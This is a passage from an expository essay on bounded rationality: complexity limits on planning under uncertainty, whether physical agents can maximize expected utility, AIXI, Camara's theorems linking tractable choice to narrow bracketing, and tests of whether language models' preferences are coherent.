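Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the optimization problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already given them good procedures for most decisions. A person facing a choice can therefore rely on a simple rule. Ho and colleagues likewise say that their calculation isn't meant to describe how people arrive at a simplified map.

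This only partly answers the objection, because evolution and learning also have limited time. If no fast method exists for finding the best procedure in general, they can't be relied on to find it either. They could still find good procedures for the environments people usually meet, much as AlphaGo Zero's training found a strong way to play Go without solving the game. Lieder and Griffiths accept a weaker claim of this kind. They define the best procedure relative to the limited information people have about their environment, and they don't expect people to match even that standard perfectly.

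The weaker claim is much more plausible, but it doesn't explain how people find their shortcuts. In the click experiments, people adopted a suitable strategy within a few dozen trials, and researchers don't yet understand how people learned it so quickly.

### Costs fitted to the data

If researchers can assume that thinking takes any amount of effort, they can explain almost any behaviour. For example, if people ignore a good route, a researcher can say that it took too much effort to consider. Lieder and Griffiths include revision in their method, but they let researchers stop when a model's predictions still differ substantially from people's behaviour, if the researchers have made reasonable attempts to model people's limitations. They present resource rationality as a tool for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

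Researchers can guard against this by fixing the assumptions before they see the data. Ho and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and applied the same penalty to every obstacle. In the first click experiment, the resource-rational model had one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, while the rival rules had between three and nine. The models were also compared on choices held back from fitting.

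Adding a preference for exploring forwards improved the model's predictions considerably. Thinking backwards may well take more effort, but that idea came from these data, so they can't also confirm it. In a separate test, 93 people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices. The model with the forward preference again predicted their behaviour best, and people were more likely to depart from forward order when doing so was more valuable.

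No comparable evidence yet supports a resource-rational account of the pruning that Huys and colleagues found. Someone could explain the pruning by assuming that looking past a large loss takes great effort, but they would need to measure that effort separately. Kuperwajs and colleagues also list as an open question how people should search if their main limitation is memory rather than a fixed penalty for each thought.

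### Lower rewards and inconsistent choices

Some shortcuts make a planner suboptimal, so it gets less of a given utility than it could. Others make it incoherent, meaning its choices violate the expected-utility axioms.

Someone who plans with a simplified map can still choose consistently. If their map always omits a certain footbridge, they make the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer who believes there is no bridge, and they sometimes walk further than necessary. But if they remember the bridge only on some days, they may prefer one route on Monday and another on Tuesday, although the routes have not changed.

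Satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, can make a choice depend on the order of the options. Lieder and Griffiths describe a person who wants to win at least \$5 and is offered seven gambles. The second always pays at least \$5.50, so the person takes it without looking at the rest. If the sixth gamble is also good enough and the list is reversed, the person may take that one instead. Satisficing can still be the best procedure when the time and effort of looking are taken into account.

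Lieder and Griffiths cite a model of limited attention in which adding a new option makes a person more likely to choose one of the old ones. An expected-utility maximizer might switch to the new option, but would have no reason to switch from one old option to another if the new one revealed nothing about them.

A person who relies on the greedy method for knapsacks may choose differently depending on how the options are presented. In the example above, someone who uses it to pick items one by one ends up with A, worth 12. If offered a direct choice between A and the pair B and C, the same person could compare the total values and would choose the pair, worth 18. Considering each choice in isolation, known as choice bracketing, can cause similar conflicts.

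Imagining a single trial before each guess lowers the person's reward in the lamp example, because they are right 58% of the time instead of 70%. It also leads them to guess differently in identical situations.

Huys and colleagues observed this kind of inconsistency in their participants. In the group with losses of 70, people usually took the profitable route through the loss when the whole problem was three moves long, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence. The first two moves didn't change which ending earned more, so a single preference for higher earnings can't explain both choices.

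## Whether the theorems bind every physical agent

People, chess programs and POMDP solvers all fall short of exact planning. It is tempting to conclude that every physical agent must. The argument has five premises:

1. Planning with hidden states is PSPACE-hard over bounded horizons and undecidable over unlimited ones.
2. So no fast procedure finds the best plan in every bounded case, and no procedure at all does so in every unlimited case.
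3. A physical agent can do only what a computer with limited time and memory could do.
4. The agent's own world is one of the cases in which its procedure fails.
5. An agent that has not found the best plan does not follow it.

Therefore, no physical agent maximizes expected utility.

The conclusion is false as stated. A program of a few lines can follow the best three-step plan for the tiger problem, so at least one physical agent maximizes expected utility in its world. Premise 1 is a pair of theorems, so one of the other premises must be wrong.

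### One world and all worlds

The theorems imply that every procedure is slow or wrong in some world. Premise 4 requires the stronger claim that this agent's procedure is slow or wrong in this agent's world. The theorems don't establish that claim, because each world can still have a procedure that is fast and correct there.

Any single POMDP with a finite horizon has an optimal policy, and a large enough table could store it. The agent would look up its observations so far and take the listed action, without planning.

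The objection succeeds if the table fits in the agent's memory. A deterministic agent's past actions follow from its past observations, so the table needs one row for each sequence of observations. With two possible observations, a table for $H$ decisions has $2^H-1$ rows, and each row needs about 1.6 bits to specify one of three actions.

| Decisions | Rows | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | About 200 bytes |
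| 40 | 1.1 trillion | About 220 gigabytes |
| 104 | $2\times10^{31}$ | More than a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could hold |
| 299 | $10^{90}$ | More than all the matter in the observable universe could hold |

The limits in the last two rows come from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) that a kilogram of matter in one litre can store about $2\times10^{31}$ bits. Lloyd later estimated that the matter in the universe can store about $10^{90}$ bits.

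The table grows much faster when observations are richer. A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can return $2^{100}$ images, or about $10^{30}$. A table that covered every pair of images would need about $10^{60}$ rows.

A policy may also have a much shorter description than its table. In the tiger problem, for example, the agent can count growls instead of storing the table. The lookup objection therefore holds only when the horizon is short or the best policy can be compressed into a simple rule. If PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, some worlds have no compact optimal policy, even with unlimited computation to prepare one.

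This kind of hardness can appear even at input sizes people might meet in practice. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed this for a problem in logic, in a result first presented in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis. They studied a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. Any circuit that correctly determines whether each statement of up to 610 symbols is true needs at least $10^{125}$ gates, so it would not fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. The proof doesn't assume P ≠ PSPACE, and it covers circuits designed in advance with unlimited effort.

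This doesn't quite give a planning problem that no physical agent could solve. An environment that rewarded correct judgements of all these statements would have to contain a circuit that judges them, so it wouldn't fit in the universe either. The POMDPs built from quantified formulas avoid this difficulty because the environment checks only one clause, but their hardness depends on an unproved assumption.

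### Having a policy and finding one

Premise 5 does not always hold, because an agent can follow an optimal policy that it never computed. It might have found the policy by luck, or received it from evolution, training or a designer.

An agent that chooses at random is much more likely to produce an optimal run than an optimal policy. Suppose it has two actions, two possible observations and ten decisions to make, and exactly one policy is optimal. If it fills in the 1,023 rows of its policy table at random, it has about one chance in $10^{308}$ of getting them all right. But a single run uses only ten rows, so the agent has one chance in 1,024 of acting optimally throughout. Someone who watched only an optimal run could mistake the agent for an expected-utility maximizer.

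Selection also requires a search, spread over many agents or generations. In a POMDP that encodes a true formula with 50 clauses and 20 "for all" variables, a flawed policy may fail only once in 52 million runs. A 95% chance of exposing the flaw would require about 157 million runs, and selection would have to repeat such tests for many candidates.

When an agent is designed, there may have been no search. Someone can choose the values of a formula's variables first, then write only clauses that those values make true. An agent given the values will satisfy every clause, although nobody solved the formula. Public-key cryptography works in a similar way. The person who creates a public key creates the matching private key with it, while everyone else has to search for the private key.

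A process that reliably supplied optimal policies for all worlds would itself be a planner, so the theorems would apply to the agent and that process together. If an agent behaves optimally in a hard world, this therefore needs an explanation other than the agent's own deliberation: something did the search earlier, someone fitted the world to the policy, or the agent was lucky.

### Typical worlds

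Premise 4 would also be doubtful if hard worlds were extremely rare. For PSPACE, they are provably not rare under at least one way of generating problems. In 2002, Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan constructed a PSPACE-complete problem whose answers are values of a polynomial over a finite set of numbers. A program that is right about most inputs can be turned into one that is right about all of them.

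Suppose a program evaluates a polynomial of degree 20 correctly at 99% of points. We can find the value at any particular point by drawing a random line through it and running the program at 21 other points on the line. Each of these points, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the program makes a mistake at one or more of them with probability at most 21%. If it makes no mistakes, the 21 values determine the polynomial along the whole line, including at the original point. Repeating this with new lines and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error negligible.

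A reduction then turns random inputs to this problem into random POMDPs. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, every fast planner gets a non-negligible fraction of the resulting threshold questions wrong. But these POMDPs encode algebra, and there is no reason to think ordinary environments resemble them.

Other random problems are mostly easy. A random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 200 clauses has about $3\times10^{18}$ satisfying assignments on average, and simple methods usually find one. With 800 clauses, the average number is about $5\times10^{-17}$, so a program that always answered "unsatisfiable" would almost never be wrong. The hard cases cluster between these, near 427 clauses. Blind MDPs that encode these formulas follow the same pattern.

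Experience with practical problems supports the same conclusion. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that examples of real-world problems that would still need P = NP are running out, apart from codebreaking. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is about problems in NP. Planning with observations is probably harder, and exact POMDP solvers can still plan only a few steps ahead on modest problems.

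Structure in the world can also make planning easier, as when sensors are informative, the state is occasionally revealed, or parts of the world don't interact. An opponent can make planning harder by steering the agent towards cases it handles badly, as the attacks on KataGo did. Good average performance is therefore weaker evidence about an agent that has opponents than about one that doesn't.

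### What would change if P equalled PSPACE

The first half of premise 2 depends on P ≠ PSPACE, but several related results do not.

| Planning problem | If P = PSPACE |
|---|---|
| POMDP, bounded horizon | Polynomial time |
| POMDP, bounded horizon, policy computed in advance | An efficient optimal policy exists |
| MDP described by variables, no limit on the horizon | Still no polynomial-time algorithm |
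| Two agents with separate observations | Still no polynomial-time algorithm |
| POMDP, unlimited horizon, total or average reward | Still undecidable |

The third and fourth rows rest on the proved separations P ≠ EXP and P ≠ NEXP. Both separations concern deterministic algorithms, so they don't by themselves rule out a fast randomized or quantum planner, though few theorists expect one.

Undecidability matters less for a physical agent than its name suggests. A robot that makes one decision per second for five billion years makes about $1.6\times10^{17}$ decisions, which is a finite horizon, so some algorithm can find its best plan, given enough time. The main obstacle for agents with finite lives is the amount of computation. An agent that discounts future rewards can also get as close to the optimum as it likes by looking a finite distance ahead.

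P ≠ PSPACE is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP, so anyone should be at least as confident in it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering a 97% confidence in P ≠ NP to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raising it to 96% after the proof of the algebraic analogue.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the algorithm behind the refutation solves satisfiability problems with short clauses but doesn't improve on known methods for NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take about $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Fortnow adds that lower bounds derived from the hypothesis may still be true, although the hypothesis can no longer be used to prove them.

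Even a proof that P = PSPACE might not help an agent. An algorithm that took $n^{100}$ steps would run in polynomial time, but it would need $10^{300}$ steps for a 1,000-bit input. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that even if P = NP, the algorithm could likewise be too slow for anyone to use.

### Energy, quantum computers and stranger machines

Premise 3 concerns physics. Lloyd started from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which implies that a system with energy $E$ can perform at most

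$$\frac{4E}{h}$$

operations per second, where $h$ is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, gives about $5\times10^{50}$.

Even at that speed, a planner can't look very far ahead. Suppose it examines every history in a world with three actions and two observations, and needs only one operation for each. In a year, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second can look 32 steps ahead, and Lloyd's computer, which is more than $10^{32}$ times as fast, can look 74 steps ahead.

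Quantum computers would help with some searches. Grover's algorithm searches $N$ possibilities with about $\sqrt N$ tests. If a classical computer can test a trillion plans for a blind agent with three actions, it can find the best 25-step plan. With the same number of tests, Grover's algorithm could find the best 50-step plan. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better if it only tests possibilities without using their structure.

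Some problems have structure that lets quantum computers gain much more. But PSPACE contains every problem that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time, as Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A classical machine can add up the contributions of all the computation's possible paths one at a time, reusing its memory, much as the depth-first planner does with histories. Quantum computers therefore can't solve undecidable problems. Whether they can solve PSPACE-complete problems quickly remains open, because nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems they can't solve in polynomial time, though most theorists believe it does.

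According to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), a recent theorem rules out large quantum speedups for computing a yes-or-no property of exponentially many random bits. The theorem doesn't cover problems whose inputs have special structure.

*Quantum POMDPs* (2014), by Jennifer Barry, Daniel Barry and Scott Aaronson, studies the case where the agent's world is quantum as well. With a polynomial or infinite horizon, the threshold problem has the same complexity as for ordinary POMDPs. But it is undecidable whether the agent can reach a goal with certainty, a question that is decidable for ordinary POMDPs. To answer this for an ordinary POMDP, the planner only has to track which states are possible. Different paths to a state can cancel out in a quantum POMDP, so the planner also needs the paths' exact amplitudes.

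In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson examined more exotic proposals. One was to dip two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water and let the film settle into the shortest network connecting the pegs. Finding that network is NP-hard in general. Aaronson tried this at home, and the film did not always form the shortest network. Physical systems that minimize energy can get stuck in a local minimum, as local search algorithms do.

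A computer that could send information into its own past would be more useful. Aaronson and John Watrous showed in 2008 that, in a standard model of such computers, the problems solvable in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE, which include exact planning over a bounded horizon. Premise 3 therefore depends on the empirical claim that no such machine is physically possible, which all the evidence so far supports.

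### Agents that do not know their world

The lookup objection imagines an agent fitted to one known world. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent for the opposite case, which starts with almost no knowledge of its environment. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. Its prior probability for receiving the sequence $e_{1:t}$ after taking actions $a_{1:t}$ is

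$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. A program one bit shorter gets twice the weight. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally later.

No computer can calculate this sum in general. Some programs run for a very long time before they produce the right output, and others never produce it. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can always distinguish the two. A computer can keep adding the weights of programs that have already produced the right output, but it can't compute how much weight is still missing.

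AIXI's policy is uncomputable even without considering a family of worlds. Fixing Hutter's programming language defines a single decision problem for AIXI, yet no program can compute its action after every possible history. A table of AIXI's actions exists for any finite lifetime, but no program can generate these tables for lifetimes of every length.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means no algorithm's successive guesses will always settle on the actions AIXI would take. A nearly optimal version is limit computable, but limit computability isn't enough for an agent to run it.

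Versions that do run give up much more. Hutter's AIXI*tl* considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision, and it requires proof that a program does not overstate its expected reward. Each decision takes on the order of $t\,2^l$ steps. For programs of 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of text, Lloyd's computer would need 94 years per decision even if each program ran for a single step.

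Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation in 2011. It replaces arbitrary programs with tree-shaped models that predict each bit from the last few, and replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search. There are 458,330 such trees of depth five or less, but the method can average over all of them with computation proportional to the depth. The agent learned to play a simplified Pac-Man with limited vision. It can't represent a world in which the next bit depends on anything before those last few bits.

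All these agents are outside the world they model, but a physical agent is part of its world. A litre of air contains about $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules, so a robot with a trillion bits of memory would need 25 billion times as much memory to record even one bit about each molecule. In general, an agent with $m$ bits of memory can't distinguish all the states of a world that has more than $2^m$ states.

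The agent may still be able to store the world's laws, which can be short, and even a complete description of itself, since a program can print its own code. But an exact simulation of the world would have to include the agent running the simulation, so the agent could not in general finish predicting its own next action before taking it. If it could, it might be built to read the prediction and do the opposite, which would make the prediction false.

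These limits lower an agent's expected utility only when the details missing from its model would change its choice. A delivery robot, for example, can ignore the positions of air molecules if they never affect which route is best.

### The claim that survives

One version of the claim needs no unproved assumption. Suppose an environment shows an agent $k$ random bits, one at a time, then asks for the value of one bit chosen at random and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. An agent that remembers everything earns 1. If an agent has only $m<k$ bits of memory, its average probability of error $p$ must satisfy

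$$-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ge1-\frac mk.$$

An agent whose memory is half as large as the list must be wrong at least 11% of the time. Ashwin Nayak proved in 1999 that the same bound holds for quantum memory. Every physical agent has finite memory, so each one earns substantially less than the best policy would in some easily described world.

This shortfall comes from a lack of storage, since the best policy is obvious. By the complexity theorems, if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, any agent design whose time and memory grow only polynomially with the size of its world will choose suboptimally in some worlds, even with enough storage to record everything it sees. In some compactly described worlds, it would obtain only a tiny fraction of the achievable reward. Extending this to quantum agents requires the corresponding assumption about quantum circuits.

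No physical agent maximizes expected utility in every world. Under a widely believed assumption, no efficient design does so even in all the worlds whose histories it can store. Whether a particular agent fails to maximize expected utility in its own world depends on that world's structure, the agent's horizon, and what earlier search or design has given it.

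## How a limited agent departs from expected-utility maximization

Like a person who relies on planning shortcuts, any limited agent can be suboptimal, incoherent or both. An incoherent agent violates the expected-utility axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against these axioms, lists four:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
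- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some random mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of them is better.

An agent can be coherent but suboptimal. For example, a chess player who only tries to keep as many pieces as possible may rank every position consistently and still lose most games. An agent can also be incoherent without losing any utility. Suppose it would choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. If it only ever chooses between tea and coffee, and tea has the higher utility, it always gets the best drink available.

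The second example works only because the agent faces few choices. An agent that maximized a given expected utility in every possible choice would satisfy all four axioms, so an incoherent agent must be suboptimal in some choice it could face. But it may never face that choice, and it may do better than a coherent agent with the same computing power in the choices it does face.

### A utility function for any behaviour

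In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates circular preferences with an agent in Berkeley that pays \$50 to go to San Francisco, \$50 to go on to San Jose and \$50 to return to Berkeley. The agent ends up where it started, \$150 poorer. No utility function that depends only on the agent's location and money can explain the trip.

A utility function that depends on the whole history can explain it easily, because the agent might simply like going round in circles. The same trick works for any deterministic policy $\pi$. Let

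$$U_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if every action in history }h\text{ is the one }\pi\text{ prescribes}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ always gets 1, the highest possible utility. So the claim that an agent maximizes some utility over histories rules out no behaviour. To predict anything, we have to say in advance what the utility may depend on.

A utility function whose inputs are too restricted can't express some goals. In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo, a critic of coherence arguments, gave the example of someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether the writer has succeeded, so a utility function over momentary states can't express this goal. A utility function over histories can, but Ngo objects that some function of this kind fits any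 behaviour. One compromise is to let utility depend only on a few stated features of the history, such as the number of years in which someone read the book. Some behaviour would then count as incoherent, but the choice of features needs its own justification.

### What different shortcuts do

An agent can replace its real objective with a simpler one and maximize that exactly. Its choices are then coherent, but it may lose value on the real objective, depending on how much the two objectives differ.

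Other agents keep the real objective but accept a small loss on each decision, which doesn't limit their total loss. Suppose options A, B and C have utilities of 10, 9.6 and 9.2, and an agent accepts anything within 0.5 of the best option available. It may choose B over A and C over B, but it will always choose A over C. A dealer could swap its A for B, then B for C, then offer A back for a fee worth 0.2 in utility. The agent would have to accept, because refusing would lose 0.6, which is more than it tolerates. It would then have A again, minus the fee, and the dealer could repeat the cycle.

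A short horizon can make an agent keep changing its plan. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem doesn't discount and always plans two steps ahead. After two growls from the same side, it prefers to listen again before opening a door (6.62 against 5.68). If the third growl agrees, opening a door is worth 9.40 and listening loses 1, so doing both is worth 8.40 in either order. If the agent breaks this tie by listening, at the next step it will either face the same tie or be back in an earlier position where it also prefers to listen. It keeps planning to open a door but never does, so it loses 1 per step forever.

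Each of these plans is optimal over the two steps it covers, but the end of the horizon moves later each time the agent replans. Planning for a fixed end date would prevent this, because the agent would eventually reach its last step. Even slight discounting would also break the tie in favour of opening the door.

Approximate beliefs can be inconsistent too. Exact updating can be intractable when the model has a compact description, and even a belief about mathematics can change as the agent thinks. Adapting an example from Arbital, suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement A a probability of 0.3. It then thinks of a lemma B that would help prove A, and gives "A and B" a probability of 0.4. Someone could pay the agent 30 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if A is true, then sell it a ticket for 40 cents that pays \$1 if both A and B are true. The agent would lose at least 10 cents whether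 or not A and B are true. Yet it might never hold the two inconsistent estimates at the same time, since thinking of B would also raise its estimate for A.

### Two attractive choices that make a bad pair

An agent can also go wrong by making decisions one at a time, even if each is good on its own. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 people to consider two decisions together and then choose an option in each.

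| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain \$240 for certain | 84% |
| | B: 25% chance of gaining \$1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: lose \$750 for certain | 13% |
| | D: 75% chance of losing \$1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

The most common pair was A and D, which 73% of people chose. Only 3% chose B and C. But adding up the payoffs shows that B and C are better:

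| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Win \$240 | Lose \$760 |
| B and C | Win \$250 | Lose \$750 |

When Tversky and Kahneman offered these combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the second. The first group had mistakenly treated the decisions separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*. With small real payments, 28% of people chose A and D. In a survey of the US population with large imaginary payments, 66% did, but only 6% did when the survey listed the four possible pairs as single options. Listing the pairs helped less in another of their examples, where it reduced the share of inferior choices from 50% to 29%, and they could not explain why.

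They also proved that almost anyone who brackets narrowly is open to this kind of mistake. For most people, the amount they would pay to replace a gamble with its average payoff changes if we add the same sum to every payoff. We can then construct one decision in which a person gives up a larger amount for certainty, and another in which they refuse to give up a smaller amount. Reversing both choices would leave them with the same risk and more money.

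The exceptions are people whose willingness to pay never changes, such as those with utility $-e^{-rx}$ for some positive $r$. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent gambles, then

$$\mathbb E\left[-e^{-r(X+Y)}\right]=-\mathbb E\left[e^{-rX}\right]\mathbb E\left[e^{-rY}\right],$$

so making each factor on the right as small as possible also gives the best total. Few people seem to avoid the problem by considering their decisions jointly. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68–78% of its experimental subjects as narrow bracketers and only 6–13% as broad ones.

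Whether choosing A and D is coherent again depends on what utility is allowed to depend on. The choice is incoherent if utility depends only on total money and more money is better, but coherent if utility is $v(x_1)+v(x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the results of the two decisions and $v$ makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

### Camara's theorem on tractable choice

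Making each decision separately, called narrow bracketing, saves a great deal of work. Thirty decisions with two options each have more than a billion combinations, but a narrow bracketer evaluates only 60 options. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) proves that for an important class of preferences, an agent with limited time can obey the expected-utility axioms only by choosing as if it bracketed narrowly.

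The model describes a single choice with many parts, such as an investor's choice of assets. The outcome is a list of numbers $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, one for each part, and the same random event may affect several of them. The agent must be able to choose between any two complete gambles and from product menus, which let it pick one option for each part in any combination.

Camara calls the agent's choices rational if they maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function of the whole list. This broad definition lets the agent value a dollar from one asset differently from a dollar from another. The tractability axiom requires a single algorithm to choose from every menu in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. With $k$ options for each of $n$ parts, the description grows in proportion to $nk$, while the number of combinations is $k^n$.

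The first theorem concerns symmetric choices, which don't change if we swap the labels of the parts. If P ≠ NP, then choices that are rational, tractable and symmetric must maximize a utility of the form

$$u(x)=f(x_1)+f(x_2)+\dots+f(x_n).$$

The best choice for each part then doesn't depend on the others, so the agent behaves exactly like a narrow bracketer. This condition is restrictive. For example, an investor who cares only about total income would have to be risk-neutral, because a function of the total splits into a separate term for each part only if it is linear.

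Camara illustrates the proof with a utility equal to the largest number in the list. The example uses a logical formula whose clauses have two terms each. The agent chooses "true" or "false" for each variable, and a random event picks one of the clauses with equal probability. Each choice adds a 1 to the list if it makes that clause true and a 0 if it doesn't. The largest number is 1 if at least one choice makes the clause true, so the expected utility is the fraction of clauses that the agent's assignment makes true.

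For the clauses "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$", every option pays 1 with probability 1/2, so a narrow bracketer has no reason to prefer any of them. But setting both variables to true satisfies only the first clause and has an expected utility of 1/2, while setting $x$ to true and $y$ to false satisfies both clauses and raises it to 1. Finding the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy is NP-hard for formulas of this kind, so maximizing expected utility here is also NP-hard. The full proof constructs similar menus for every symmetric utility that isn't a sum of separate terms.

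Without symmetry, a tractable agent can account for some connections between choices. For example, someone's need for snow boots and for swimsuits may depend on where they live, so they can work out what they would buy in each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. It remains tractable as long as the connections are sparse enough.

Two parts are linked if the utility function can't evaluate them separately. The Hadwiger number measures how sparse these links are. It is the largest number of parts that can remain after deleting parts, or merging linked ones, until every remaining part is linked to every other. If this number grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$, an agent with suitable advice can maximize expected utility in polynomial time.

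Camara's second theorem is that if the Hadwiger number grows any faster, the problem is intractable. The proof assumes that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, even with polynomial-size advice. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which this assumption implies, so the assumption is also false and the exact boundary no longer has a proof. The same reduction still shows that maximization is intractable if the number grows like a power of $n$, provided that NP is not contained in P/poly. The theorem about symmetric choices needs only P ≠ NP.

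### When breaking the axioms pays

Suppose the agent's real objective is $\sqrt{x_1+\dots+x_n}$, which is not a sum of separate terms and is intractable to maximize exactly. The agent could stay coherent by maximizing an easier utility function, or use an approximation that violates the expected-utility axioms. Camara proves that if NP is not contained in P/poly, the fraction of the optimum that any coherent and tractable agent can guarantee falls towards zero as $n$ grows. A tractable but incoherent agent can always guarantee at least half of the optimum.

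The proof uses a menu like this one, with 100 parts and 102 equally likely events. Each part has a "bunched" option, which yields 1 in each of the last two events, and a "spread" option, which yields 1 only in an event of its own. When each part is considered separately, the bunched option has twice the expected payoff of the spread option.

| Method | Result | Expected value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
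| Choose each part separately | A total of 100 in two events | 2 × √100 / 102 = 0.196 |
| Greedy rule | A total of 1 in 101 events | 101 × √1 / 102 = 0.990 |

The greedy rule decides on one part at a time, taking its earlier choices into account but assuming all later parts will add nothing. Here it picks the bunched option for the first part. A second bunched option would add 2(√2 − 1)/102, or about 0.83/102, while a spread option adds 1/102, so it picks spread options for the rest. This happens to be the best combination. The narrow bracketer gets about 20% of that combination's value, and with 10,000 parts would get about 2%.

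A coherent agent could have a more complicated utility function than a narrow bracketer. But if its choices are tractable, it must value the parts in some large set separately, and it will choose wrongly from a menu built from those parts.

The greedy rule breaks the continuity axiom because it acts as if the first part mattered infinitely more than the second, the second infinitely more than the third, and so on. Camara also describes an agent that runs both the greedy rule and any coherent rule, then takes the better result. This agent never does worse than the coherent rule and always gets at least half of the optimum, but it is more seriously inconsistent than the greedy rule because it chooses as if its utility function changed from one menu to another.

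These theorems don't directly cover POMDPs, where the agent learns new information between decisions. They are also worst-case results. Camara's later article *Tractable Choice* considers an algorithm that finds the best option within a minute in 99% of cases and picks a worse one in the rest. This may be a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't count as rational because the standard definition requires the best option every time. The trilemma between coherence, tractability and good results therefore still allows an agent to obey the axioms in nearly all the choices it actually faces.

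### Flaws that others can't find

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation. But he argues on Arbital that training, designers or the agent itself will tend to remove any flaw that wastes resources and is easy to detect. So although a highly optimized agent will have some inconsistencies, he doesn't expect people to be able to predict specific ones.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* makes this idea relative to an observer. An agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong or think of a better strategy for achieving its goals. A casual player should regard a modern chess program as efficient. If the program makes a move that looks like a mistake, the player should assume the move is good. A stronger program might still recognize a real mistake.

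Complexity theory gives some support to this view. An agent might assign different probabilities to two logically equivalent formulas. Anyone who wanted to profit from this would first have to discover the equivalence, which may take more computation than they have.

But strength alone doesn't make an agent efficient. The Go program KataGo misjudged rings of stones, and optimizing it against ordinary opponents had not removed this flaw. After a specially trained opponent discovered the flaw, much weaker players could predict and exploit it.

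Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* argues that very powerful agents will usually have been strongly optimized or will go on to optimize themselves. It allows for an exception if someone builds an agent by applying huge amounts of computing power to known algorithms, then prevents it from improving itself or creating other agents. It also suggests that a harmless flaw might persist, since removing it would bring the agent no benefit.

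Camara's results suggest that the best method available to an agent with limited computation may violate the expected-utility axioms. Optimizing such an agent for performance can therefore remove obvious waste without making it coherent.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can avoid certain losses without being an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still has none if the Paris salary rises slightly. It isn't indifferent between the two jobs, because it would then prefer the better-paid Paris job to the one in Rome. It might exchange the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then exchange that for the original Paris job, and end up with a lower salary. Its preferences are incomplete, which violates the axioms of expected-utility theory, but it can avoid this kind of loss if it remembers the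 options it has given up and never accepts one that is worse than any of them.

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that humans and other animals lack the stable, unified goals of an expected-utility maximizer, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce such goals. The claim is partly empirical, and researchers have begun to test it on language models.

### How consistent are language models?

A common test has a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fits a utility to each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that models make coherent choices in such tests, and that larger models are more coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, including animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used for fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case.

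This accuracy is compatible with systematic inconsistency. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking plus random noise that affects all options alike, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, which a single ranking with this kind of noise could not explain.

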